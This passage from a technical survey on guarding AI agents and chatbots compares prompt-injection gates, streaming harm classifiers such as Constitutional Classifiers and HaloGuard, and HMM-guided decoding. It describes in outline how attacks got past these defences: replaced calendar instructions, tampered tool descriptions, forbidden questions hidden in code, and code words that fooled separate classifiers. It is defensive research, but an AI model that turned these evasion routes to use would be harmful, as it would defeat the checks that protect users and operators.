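In tests with the model Kimi K2 on AgentDojo, each signal was removed in turn. Removing the language model's rating raised the attack success rate from 0.5% to 5.0% and lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 83% to 66%. Removing any of the other three signals, including the consequence score, also let more attacks through.

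The table scores only the tool, so a transfer of 5 euros gets the same score as one of 50,000. *AgentTrust* (2026) instead describes a language model that reads the action's details and rates the action on five dimensions: data exposure, system impact, risk to credentials, departure from the task and reversibility. The model then returns a verdict of allow, warn, block or review. It can take the amount into account, but hostile text in the action's details might influence its rating, which cannot happen with a fixed table.

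### Limits from the request and from past runs

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that measures quantities that build up during a task, such as emails sent or money spent, and sets a limit for each instead of estimating the probability of an attack. The idea goes back to a 2004 report in which JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed making acceptable risk an explicit part of access decisions.

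Some limits come from the user's request. Before the agent starts, a language model extracts any permitted values ("send it to Alice"), limits on a single action ("at most 200 euros per transfer") and limits on a total ("no more than three emails"). The gate blocks any call that would break one of these limits.

The other limits come from earlier harmless runs of similar tasks. The gate blocks tools that those runs never used. It also counts all tool calls, calls that change data or contact other parties, and tokens. If $q_k$ is the amount of quantity $k$ used so far and $\Delta q_k$ is the amount that the next step would add, the gate holds the call when

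$$q_k + \Delta q_k > \theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ starts at the 95th percentile of the earlier runs. A held call does not run, and the gate asks the agent to reconsider. The limit then rises to $1.5\,\theta_k$.

For example, if 95% of earlier mail tasks needed ten tool calls or fewer, the gate holds the eleventh call. The limit then rises to 15, so the same call will run if the agent proposes it again. These limits therefore interrupt an unusual run without necessarily stopping it. By design, each limit also interrupts about 5% of harmless tasks.

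How well this protects the firm depends on what the owner asked for. If the request was to pay the printer 200 euros, the gate blocks a transfer to the stranger because the recipient is wrong. The request "Deal with this morning's mail" names no recipient or amount, but the gate would still block the transfer if earlier mail tasks had never included a transfer. If they had, a transfer of 1,840 euros would raise two of the counts by one each and probably exceed neither limit.

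RATION has no combined score, so low token use cannot make up for an unauthorised recipient. In SIEVE, a high value for one signal can make up for a low value in another.

Du and colleagues added the four kinds of limit one at a time. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, attacks succeeded 53.7% of the time without a gate. Limits on single actions, drawn from the user's request, reduced this to 22.4%. Adding limits on totals reduced it to 9.1%, a list of permitted tools to 5.9%, and statistical limits based on past behaviour to 1.4%. The last step also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 64% to 57%. In the telecom part of another benchmark, DTap, the statistical limits did not reduce attack success at all. Most of the protection came from the user's request, although the statistical limits are the more novel part of the design.

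### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

The table shows the main results with fixed attacks. The last two columns give the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Gate | Benchmark | Attack success without gate | Attack success with gate | Tasks completed without gate | Tasks completed with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIEVE | AgentDojo | 12.0% | 0.3% | 89.7% | 87.6% |
| SIEVE | AgentLure | 33.1% | 5.9% | 100% | 97.5% |
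| RATION | AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| RATION | AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| RATION | ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |
| RATION | DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |

Both gates stopped nearly every attack on AgentDojo and reduced the share of tasks completed by two or three percentage points. The results are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different models and attacks. Liang and colleagues averaged over four ways of wording the injection, three of which rarely worked even without a gate, while Du and colleagues used only the most effective wording. The drops in task completion on AgentDyn are also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 12 points on each figure.

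A gate can easily stop attacks if it also stops most of the agent's work. On AgentLure, where the right action depends on what the agent finds along the way, a stricter gate, IPIGuard, had an attack success rate of 2.8%, but the agent completed only 42.5% of tasks. On DTap, a gate that restricts the available tools had an attack success rate of 11.2%, lower than RATION's, but the agent completed only 29% of tasks.

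DTap is the hardest of these tests. It covers 14 areas of work, and an automated attacker developed the injections by trial and error. Even with RATION, attack success ranged from 0% on macOS tasks to 39% on medical ones, so a rate near zero on AgentDojo is weak evidence of a low rate in harder settings.

Of 320 attacks on AgentLure, 19 succeeded against SIEVE, all because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an outside source whose contents the attacker had replaced. In one case, the user told the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event. The attacker had changed the item to sharing a budget file with an outsider, and SIEVE approved the action. None of the score's signals could reveal the change, because the original text was gone. Preventing this kind of attack requires independent evidence of what the source originally contained.

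SIEVE's results also depend on a language model that simulates the user and answers the confirmation requests. A busy person might approve more of them. The gate reduced task completion more when GPT-5.4 mini was the agent, from 90% to 85% without an attack and from 32% to 21% under attack.

RATION depends on good records of past work. In the main tests, those records came from other tasks in the same benchmark, which is close to ideal. When Du and colleagues used synthetic requests to set the limits, attack success hardly changed, but the share of ASB tasks completed fell from 80% to 48%. A firm that had just installed an assistant would have no such records, and limits set from synthetic requests could block much of its ordinary work.

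Limits on quantities can also prevent harm when there is no attacker. An agent without a gate did something unsafe in ten of 12 tasks where a web page was missing, usually by searching parts of the site the user had not asked about. With RATION, none of the 12 runs was unsafe.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks tests a gate against attackers who don't know it is there. Liang and colleagues gave a language model SIEVE's scoring rules, thresholds and a record of how SIEVE had handled each original attack, then let the model reword each injection once. The attack success rate rose from 5.9% to 7.5%. The increase is small, but allowing only one rewording is a weak test because a real attacker could keep trying.

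Du and colleagues tested attackers who knew how RATION worked and had up to 200 attempts per task, with feedback after each. In the telecom part of DTap, the attack success rate rose from 6.4% to between 12% and 16%, depending on the method. All these successes relied on changing the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. When Du and colleagues repeated the attacks and restored the original descriptions before each run, the rate was 1.2%.

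Their comparison of RATION with other gates under adaptive attack is less informative, because they developed the attacks against RATION and reused them on the others. The results probably understate how vulnerable the other gates would be to attacks made for them. Even so, most had higher attack success rates than RATION.

### A risk score from the model's hidden states

All of the scores so far come from outside the agent's model. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, looked for one inside it. A model's hidden states are the lists of numbers that it computes for each token on the way to an output. Dong and colleagues took the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ just before the model began its response and trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum turned into a probability:

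$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b).$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned from examples, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe estimates whether the latest tool result contains an injection.

Dong and colleagues tested the probe on eight open-weight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, using AgentDojo tasks, attacks and system instructions that were not in its training data. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with an injection scores higher than one without, ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 (chance is 0.5). These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers picked each model's best layer using the same test data.

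The probe measures exposure to an injection, not the probability that the attack will succeed. A model may contain a clear signal of an injection whether it obeys the injection or ignores it. If a gate blocked the agent whenever the probe fired, anyone who could place an injection on a web page could stop the agent from using that page.

Dong and colleagues use the score to trigger a warning instead. When it exceeds 0.5, they insert a short passage about the danger of injected instructions at the start of the model's reasoning, and again on each of the next three turns. They tested this on six models, using difficult attacks from AgentDojo. The table gives the results for four of them, with the attack success rate first, then the share of tasks completed when there is no attack.

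| Model | No defence | Reminder in every tool result | Warning at every turn | Warning when the probe fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 18.2% / 68.0% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% / 70.6% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% / 91.4% | 0.0% / 93.5% | 0.0% / 91.1% | 0.0% / 91.8% |

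If warnings appeared only when the probe fired, they stopped about as many attacks as warnings at every turn, and the models completed more of their ordinary tasks. For the two larger models, though, a plain reminder attached to every tool result worked about as well without a probe. The probe helped Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B most.

An unnecessary warning is much less disruptive than a blocked payment, so this use of the score can tolerate more false alarms. Blocking actions based on the same score would bring back the base-rate problem, despite the high AUROC.

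A probe normally requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model do not have. Dong and colleagues found a possible workaround, which is to give Qwen3-8B the transcripts of other models' sessions and probe its hidden states instead. This detected injections about as well as probing the other models directly. The probes also kept an AUROC above 0.95 when attackers reworded injections until they worked, or added text telling the model not to represent the injection internally. However, neither attack directly optimised the wording to lower the probe's score, as an attacker who knew about the probe might do.

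## Classifiers that stop an output while it is being written

Most chat assistants display a reply while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that replies in a sample of traffic to Anthropic's model Claude averaged about 600 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, a reply of that length would take 12 seconds to write. If a gate checks only the finished reply, the user has had most of that time to read it before the check begins. The application can delete the reply from the screen, but the user may already have copied it. If the application holds the reply back until the check is complete, the user waits at least 12 seconds for the first word.

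A streaming classifier scores the reply as it grows, and the application stops the reply partway if the score gets too high. Harmless replies appear without delay, but the classifier has to score each reply before it is complete.

### Stopping too early or too late

*FreoStream* (2026) sets out the task formally. After each token, the classifier takes the user's request and the prefix and returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). The judgement usually comes from a risk score $s_t$, and the simplest rule stops the reply at the first token where the score reaches a threshold $\theta$:

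$$t^* = \min\{t : s_t \ge \theta\}.$$

Later text cannot reverse a stop, so whether a reply is stopped depends on its highest score, and one stray high score can end a harmless reply. Many stopping rules therefore average the scores or require more than one high score.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes two timing errors. A gate can stop a reply too early, when it would have ended safely, or too late, after harmful text is already on the screen. In the paper's example, a reply that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Lowering the threshold makes late stops rarer but early stops more common. Ordinary accuracy figures do not show late stops, because a harmful reply counts as caught wherever the gate stops it.

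As a compromise, the classifier in *SentGuard* (2026) checks less often, at the end of each sentence, while the model is already writing the next one. The application displays only sentences that have passed. At 50 tokens a second, waiting for a 25-token sentence to finish delays the display by about half a second.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic built classifiers to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main concern was universal jailbreaks, ways of wording requests that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field.

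The training data comes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in plain language. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model without safety training writes requests on these subjects, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translate and paraphrase the examples, add known jailbreaks and invent new attacks. The developers can cover a new threat by changing the list and generating new data.

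The system uses two fine-tuned language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads only the answer and scores it after every token. Because the output classifier could not decipher an answer written in a private code, the developers also trained the input classifier to block requests that try to set up such a code.

The training data has labels only for complete answers, so Sharma and colleagues give every prefix the label of the finished answer. If $y$ is that label (1 for harmful) and $x_{\le t}$ is the prefix after $t$ of the answer's $T$ tokens, training minimises

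$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid x_{\le t})\big).$$

The binary cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}$ is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For any prefix, the sum is smallest when the score equals the share of training answers starting with that prefix that end up harmful. The score therefore estimates one minus the compliance probability, and the method resembles FUDGE.

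During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace each prefix's own score with the highest score so far, because the highest score determines whether the gate stops the answer. An early peak in a harmless answer then counts as an error at every later token too.

An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, covering chemical weapons only, reduced the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. It refused about 19 more of 5,000 ordinary conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

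Those tests scored complete answers, so Sharma and colleagues separately checked whether the classifier stopped harmful answers early enough. The system blocked 96.7% of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts. Where the output classifier had blocked an attempt, they cut the answer off at the token where the score first crossed the threshold, and a language model judged whether the remaining text was already harmful. It judged the text harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, compared with about 330 attempts that the system did not block.

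The 1.17% understates how often the output classifier is late, because the total includes attempts that the input classifier blocked before Claude wrote anything. If the output classifier made 2,000 of the blocks, about 6% of those came too late.

### A cheaper second generation

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first system. Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the fact that the two classifiers worked separately. In one attack, they hid pieces of a forbidden question in a long computer program and asked the model to reassemble and answer it. In another, the model referred to chemical ingredients as "food flavorings", which looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the request.

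Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with a single classifier that reads both together. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Testers found two in 226,000 attempts, about half the rate they found against the separate classifiers (13 in 695,000). The new classifier took 50% more compute to run.

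To reduce computation, the final system first applies a linear probe to Claude's hidden states, much like the probe that Dong and colleagues used to detect injections. Claude computes these states anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. In a trial on a month of traffic from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

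Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, but the two figures come from different traffic and different rules. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the drop was only about a third, from 0.073% for a system with separate classifiers. Two intermediate versions without the probe refused even less traffic, at 0.036% and 0.038%.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also weak. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous version's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since the final system needs only about an eighth as much.

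### Present harm and predicted harm

Cunningham and colleagues also changed what the score measures. Suppose two training answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, then one gives instructions for making a weapon and the other stays harmless. If every prefix gets the label of its finished answer, the paragraph is labelled harmful once and harmless once, so training pushes its score towards 0.5. That score is correct as a prediction of how the answer will end, but too high as a judgement of the paragraph itself.

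Their probe is meant to detect harm that is already present. During training, they average the raw score over 16 tokens so that a single spike has little effect. They then weight the error at each token by

$$w_t \propto \exp(\bar z_t),$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score before its conversion to a probability. A token with $\bar z_t = 3$ (a probability of 95%) counts about 400 times as much as one with $\bar z_t = -3$ (5%). A low score on a harmless opening therefore costs almost nothing, even if the answer ends badly, while a high score anywhere in a harmless answer costs a lot.

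The earlier example of the reply to the stranger's invoice shows why present harm and predicted harm need different thresholds. The compliance probability was 0.425 after the assistant had written "Thank you, the payment". Out of 1,000 replies that begin this way, 575 would break the firm's policy by promising the money, so the predicted harm is 0.575. It rises to 0.9 if the next token is "will". The present harm is still zero because the reply has not promised anything. The table shows what each rule would have done by the end of that token if the scores were accurate.

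| Stopping rule | Acceptable replies cut off | Bad replies stopped | Bad replies still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted harm of at least 0.5 | 425 | 575 | 0 |
| Predicted harm of at least 0.85 | 60 | 540 | 35 |
| Present harm of at least 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 575 |

A threshold of 0.5 is reasonable for present harm, because a score above it means the text so far more likely than not breaks the policy. With predicted harm, the same threshold cuts off 425 acceptable replies. However, a gate based on present harm stops the 575 bad replies only once the promise is on the screen. That may be tolerable for a long set of instructions, which is of little use until most of it has appeared. The gate would not protect a bank password, which takes only a few tokens, unless the application also delayed the display.

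The most direct way to train a classifier to detect present harm is to mark where the violation begins in each answer. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the errors, which let their probe learn from labels for whole exchanges. A classifier that predicts harm also needs only a label for each finished answer, but its training answers should come from the model that the gate will protect, because another model might continue the same prefix differently. Those answers should also include a realistic share of bad endings, for the base-rate reasons described earlier.

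*Predict, Don't React* (2026) argues for predicting harm. Its classifier, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a prefix are, so nobody has to mark where harm begins in the training data. It caught more harmful replies than a comparable classifier trained with those marks, and stopped more of them in time.

### Labels for individual words

A classifier trained on complete answers can do badly on partial ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tested this with models of several sizes, using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 on complete answers. When it had to score each answer as it was being written, its macro F1 fell to 0.79 and it stopped 37% of the harmless answers.

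The model probably based its classifications mostly on the prompt and made little use of the answer. Nearly 99% of the harmful answers in the data respond to harmful prompts, but so do 37% of the harmless ones. A rule that stopped every reply to a harmful prompt would have a macro F1 of 0.78 and cut off about 37% of harmless answers, and both figures are very close to the model's.

Li and colleagues trained the Streaming Content Monitor on labels for individual tokens instead. Their dataset, FineHarm, contains 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers. A language model marks the harmful sentences in each answer. Within those sentences, a program labels nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and words such as "the" and "of" as harmless. This method is crude, because it labels "email" as harmful in any sentence about breaking into someone's email. It still gave better results than asking GPT-4o-mini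 which words to delete to make the answer harmless.

During training, one part of the model scores each token and another scores the whole answer. A third term in the training objective ties them together with a rule: if the answer is harmful, at least one of its tokens must be. If $c_{\text{ans}}$ is the score for the whole answer and $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest token score, the degree to which the model satisfies the rule is

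$$P = 1 - c_{\text{ans}} + c_{\text{ans}}\,c_{\text{tok}},$$

and the penalty is $-\log P$. For example, if the whole answer scores 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2, then $P$ is 0.28 and the penalty is 1.27. Raising the highest token score to 0.9 increases $P$ to 0.91 and reduces the penalty to 0.09. The rule works in only one direction. If the answer's score is zero, $P$ is 1 whatever the token scores are, so only the token labels discourage false alarms in harmless answers.

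After training, Li and colleagues remove the part that scores the whole answer. The monitor then stops a reply at the $k$-th token that scores above a threshold. Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. With $k$ set to 4, the three sizes of monitor had macro F1 scores between 0.956 and 0.979, similar to classifiers that read the complete answer. Without the rule, the medium-sized monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.925.

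On average, the monitor had read 18% of the tokens when it stopped a harmful answer. That is about 75 words, since the harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words. The figure doesn't show how many stops came too late, because it measures how much text the model had written, not how much of it was harmful. The training and test answers also came from the same dataset and were labeled the same way, so the monitor might do worse on other text.

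### A classifier that judged the prompt

Lenin and colleagues tested directly whether a streaming classifier's score depends on the answer. The classifier, HaloGuard 2.0, is an open-weight model with 0.8 billion parameters. An extra layer, called a token-level head, turns its hidden state after each answer token into a probability that the answer so far is unsafe. In the training data, tokens are labeled safe until the first unsafe passage begins and unsafe after that. Errors within 16 tokens of that point count up to five times as much. The score should therefore measure harm already present in the answer.

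The first version of the model did not learn this. Only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe answers in its training data had any safe text before the unsafe part began, so a classifier could do well on this data by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer.

To measure this shortcut, Lenin and colleagues wrote a test with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one became harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The first version of the classifier stopped only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never stopped only the safe one. On the harmful answers, its median first stop came 40 tokens before the onset of harm. The classifier was mostly reacting to the prompt, so these early stops are not good evidence that it predicted the harm.

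When the researchers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe ones, false alarms fell by half but recall dropped by 17 points. They then made 106,043 new answers in which the safe and unsafe versions responded to the same prompt, had similar wording and came from the same generator. About half of the unsafe versions began with safe text. The researchers trained the model further on these answers, then averaged the new model's weights with the old model's.

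The released model stops an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. On six English benchmarks, its macro F1 was 0.836, up from 0.728 for the first version. It stopped 14.3% of safe answers and missed 19.5% of unsafe ones. The false alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because several of the benchmarks focus on sensitive subjects. But the F1 may be too high, since the researchers designed the new training data partly around the first version's errors on the same benchmarks.

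Averaging the weights improved the overall score but made the model worse at catching answers that became harmful partway through. In an earlier round of training, the retrained model alone had a recall of 72.6% on these answers and a macro F1 of 0.763. After averaging, the recall fell to 47.6% and the macro F1 rose to 0.810. An operator who chose by macro F1 would therefore pick the averaged model, which misses more than half of these answers.

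HaloGuard's reported time of 0.37 milliseconds per token is an average across 64 replies checked at once on one graphics processor. Checking one token in each of the 64 replies takes 23.7 milliseconds, so the classifier can keep up with about 42 tokens a second in each reply. If the protected model writes faster than that, the application has to slow the display down or accept that replies will be stopped later.

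### What the user is left with

A gate that acts on harm already present in a reply usually stops it after the user has seen some of the harmful text. For the most severe kinds of harm, Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of output. The software that delivers the text must also act on the stop immediately. In the tests of Constitutional Classifiers, one apparent universal jailbreak was actually a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

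Stopping is less awkward when the output is a tool call, because the call has no effect until another program runs it, although the task may still be left unfinished.

Even a perfectly timed stop leaves the user with an incomplete answer. The reply to the stranger might end at "Thank you, the payment will", and a false alarm might cut off an acceptable answer to a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds. The classifier does not generate a replacement. Li and colleagues suggest that the application could refuse, generate a new answer or switch to another model. Generating a new answer takes more time, and if the model and prompt are the same, it is as likely to break the policy as the first.

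In the invoice example, a gate could have chosen "needs" instead of "will" and let the reply continue. Cunningham and colleagues list using classifier signals during sampling as future work. Such a gate needs a score for every possible next token, and running a separate classifier on 50,000 candidates at each step would be far too slow.

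## A hidden Markov model that looks ahead

TRACE, Weng and colleagues' method, estimates how likely the finished text is to comply after each possible next token. It does this for all the tokens in one calculation, which adds about 10% to the time a model takes to write. A hidden Markov model (HMM), fitted to imitate the language model, supplies the possible endings and their probabilities, and a very simple classifier scores the finished texts. The experiments cover toxic language, role-play and political content, but not scams or fraud.

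### Reweighting by Bayes' rule

Let $s$ mean that the finished text obeys the policy, and let $C$ be the compliance probability defined earlier. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the next token $x_t$ among replies that will obey the policy:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, s) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; C(x_{\le t})}{C(x_{<t})}.$$

This rule raised "needs" from 30% to 64% in the invoice example. The denominator, which is the compliance probability before the token, is the same for every candidate, so a program can leave it out and rescale the products instead.

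If $C$ were exact, using the rule at every token would multiply each reply's original probability by its final grade and divide it by the compliance probability at the start. The other terms cancel because each token's numerator $C(x_{\le t})$ is the next token's denominator. Replies with a grade of 0 would never appear, and replies with a grade of 1 would keep their relative probabilities.

FUDGE uses the same rule, but its classifier has to predict the final grade from a fragment. As *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) points out, this is a different task from ordinary classification, so an off-the-shelf classifier won't work. TRACE's classifier only has to grade complete texts, because the HMM looks ahead.

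### Fitting the HMM to the language model

The training procedure comes from Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*. A program samples a large number of texts from the language model and adjusts the HMM to make those texts as probable as possible. With enough samples, this minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

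$$D = \sum_x p_{\text{lm}}(x) \log \frac{p_{\text{lm}}(x)}{p_{\text{hmm}}(x)}.$$

To adjust the HMM, the program repeatedly estimates which hidden states produced each text, then uses those estimates to update the model's probabilities. All texts must be the same length, so the program pads shorter ones with end markers. The HMM allows only end markers after the first one.

Weng and colleagues sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2 Large, which took 18 hours on one graphics card. Fitting an HMM with 4,096 hidden states took another two hours. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the HMM has about 17 million transition probabilities and 200 million emission probabilities. Training it doesn't involve a policy, so the same HMM can be used with any rule an operator adds later.

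Zhang and colleagues saved their HMM at several stages of training and used each version to steer the language model towards sentences containing given words. The language model produced better sentences when steered by the versions that imitated it better.

### Why each token has one weight

TRACE's classifier gives every token in the vocabulary a fixed weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights together:

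$$p(s \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i).$$

A token with weight 1 leaves the grade unchanged, and a token with weight 0.1 reduces it to a tenth. Because the grade is a product of token weights, a program can sum over possible futures without listing any complete texts. It averages the weight of the last token first, then the one before it, and so on. If a neural classifier graded the text instead, the program would have to write out and grade every possible ending, because the classifier reads a text as a whole.

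To find the weights for toxicity, Weng and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue a set of prompts and scored the results with Perspective API, Google's service for rating toxic comments. They fitted the weights by minimising the squared error between the logarithms of the classifier's grades and the correct ones, which penalises missed toxicity most. If the classifier gives a text 0.5, the error is about 2.6 when the correct grade is 0.1 and about 0.35 when it is 0.9.

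They also sharpened the Perspective scores before fitting. If $p$ is the original probability that a text is not toxic, the target is

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(10 \ln \frac{p}{1-p} + 3\right).$$

A text with $p = 0.5$ gets a target of 95%, one with 0.4 gets 26%, and one with 0.2 gets about 0.002%, so the targets work almost like a pass/fail threshold. This makes the gate stricter, but its compliance probability is no longer a calibrated estimate of how often texts turn out toxic.

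### The backward and forward passes

The backward pass calculates how well the rest of the text is likely to do from each hidden state. Let $B_k(z)$ be the expected product of the next $k$ weights if the HMM is now in state $z$, with $B_0(z) = 1$. Then

$$B_k(z) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z)\; \bar w(z')\; B_{k-1}(z'), \qquad \bar w(z') = \sum_x p(x \mid z')\, w(x).$$

For example, suppose an HMM has two states, A and B. A is followed by A with probability 0.9, and B by B with probability 0.8. State A emits "pay" with probability 0.05, and state B emits it with probability 0.6. "Pay" has weight 0.1. All other tokens have weight 1, so the backward pass can treat them as a single token, "ok". The average weight of a token is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.955 from A and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.46 from B.

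| Tokens left | Expected weight from A | Expected weight from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.955 + 0.1 × 0.46 = 0.906 | 0.2 × 0.955 + 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.559 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.955 × 0.906 + 0.1 × 0.46 × 0.559 = 0.804 | 0.2 × 0.955 × 0.906 + 0.8 × 0.46 × 0.559 = 0.379 |

None of these numbers depends on the prefix, so the program can calculate them once, before the model writes anything, and reuse them for every reply. For 4,096 states and 32 tokens, the table has only about 131,000 entries.

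The forward pass updates the probability of each hidden state as the reply grows. Suppose the reply so far is "Thank you, the payment", and two more tokens will follow the next one. The language model gives "needs" a probability of 0.4 and "will" 0.6. Before the next token is chosen, the HMM gives states A and B equal probability. If A emits "needs" with probability 0.09 and B with 0.01, the probability of A after "needs" is 0.9. If A emits "will" with probability 0.03 and B with 0.07, the probability of A after "will" is 0.3.

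The two passes together give each candidate's compliance probability:

- "needs": 0.9 × 0.804 + 0.1 × 0.379 = 0.761
- "will": 0.3 × 0.804 + 0.7 × 0.379 = 0.506

Multiplying by the language model's probabilities gives 0.4 × 0.761 = 0.305 and 0.6 × 0.506 = 0.304, so after rescaling each token has a probability of about 50%. Both tokens have weight 1, so neither counts against the reply by itself. The probability of "will" falls by ten percentage points only because "pay" is more likely to follow it.

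If a candidate's own weight were below 1, the program would multiply by that too. The weights of tokens already written are the same for all candidates, so they cancel out. The answer is exact for the HMM, since it includes every possible ending with its correct probability.

With $h$ hidden states, a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a text of $n$ tokens, the backward pass takes time proportional to $n(h^2 + hV)$, and each new token takes time proportional to $h^2 + hV$. For GPT-2's vocabulary, that is a few hundred million multiplications per token, which a graphics card can do in parallel. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the size of the language model, so the 10% overhead should shrink for larger models unless they also need larger HMMs.

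Weng and colleagues report that fitting new weights to add a rule takes up to ten seconds, compared with five hours for GeDi, which trains a second language model for each attribute. GeDi also makes generation two to three times slower. Other researchers measured both GeDi figures, probably on different hardware.

### Results on toxic language

The main test follows *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021). GPT-2 Large continues 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times each, and Perspective API scores the continuations for toxicity. One measure of toxicity is the highest score among the 25, averaged over the prompts. The other is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, GPT-2 XL, and lower values usually mean more fluent text. Diversity is the number of different two-token sequences relative to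 the length of the text.

Weng and colleagues trained the DPO model themselves but copied the other baselines' scores from earlier papers. For example, the scores for PPO and Quark come from *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022).

| Method | Approach | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | No control | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.57 | 0.87 |
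| PPLM | Classifier adjusts hidden states | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | Second language model reweights tokens | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.03 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | Two extra language models reweight tokens | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| MuCoLa | Repeated sampling of whole texts | 0.308 | 8.8% | 29.92 | 0.82 |
| FUDGE | Classifier trained on prefixes | 0.302 | 37.1% | 12.97 | 0.78 |
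| PPO | Reinforcement learning | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | Reinforcement learning | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.80 |
| DPO | Training on pairs of better and worse texts | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.59 | 0.76 |
| TRACE | HMM and token weights | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.51 | 0.87 |
| TRACE, sharpened | Same, with stricter reweighting | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.83 | 0.85 |

The last version also sharpens the compliance probability at each step of generation, by an adjustable amount. More sharpening reduces toxicity further but makes the text less fluent.

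Much of the table compares scores from different tests. PPLM and DAPT both reduced toxicity in Liu and colleagues' own test, where unmodified GPT-2 scored 0.527 and 52.0% of prompts had a toxic continuation, although the table makes both methods appear to increase it. The baselines probably differ because Google changed the scoring service between the tests. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found that such changes can alter the conclusions researchers draw about the same models.

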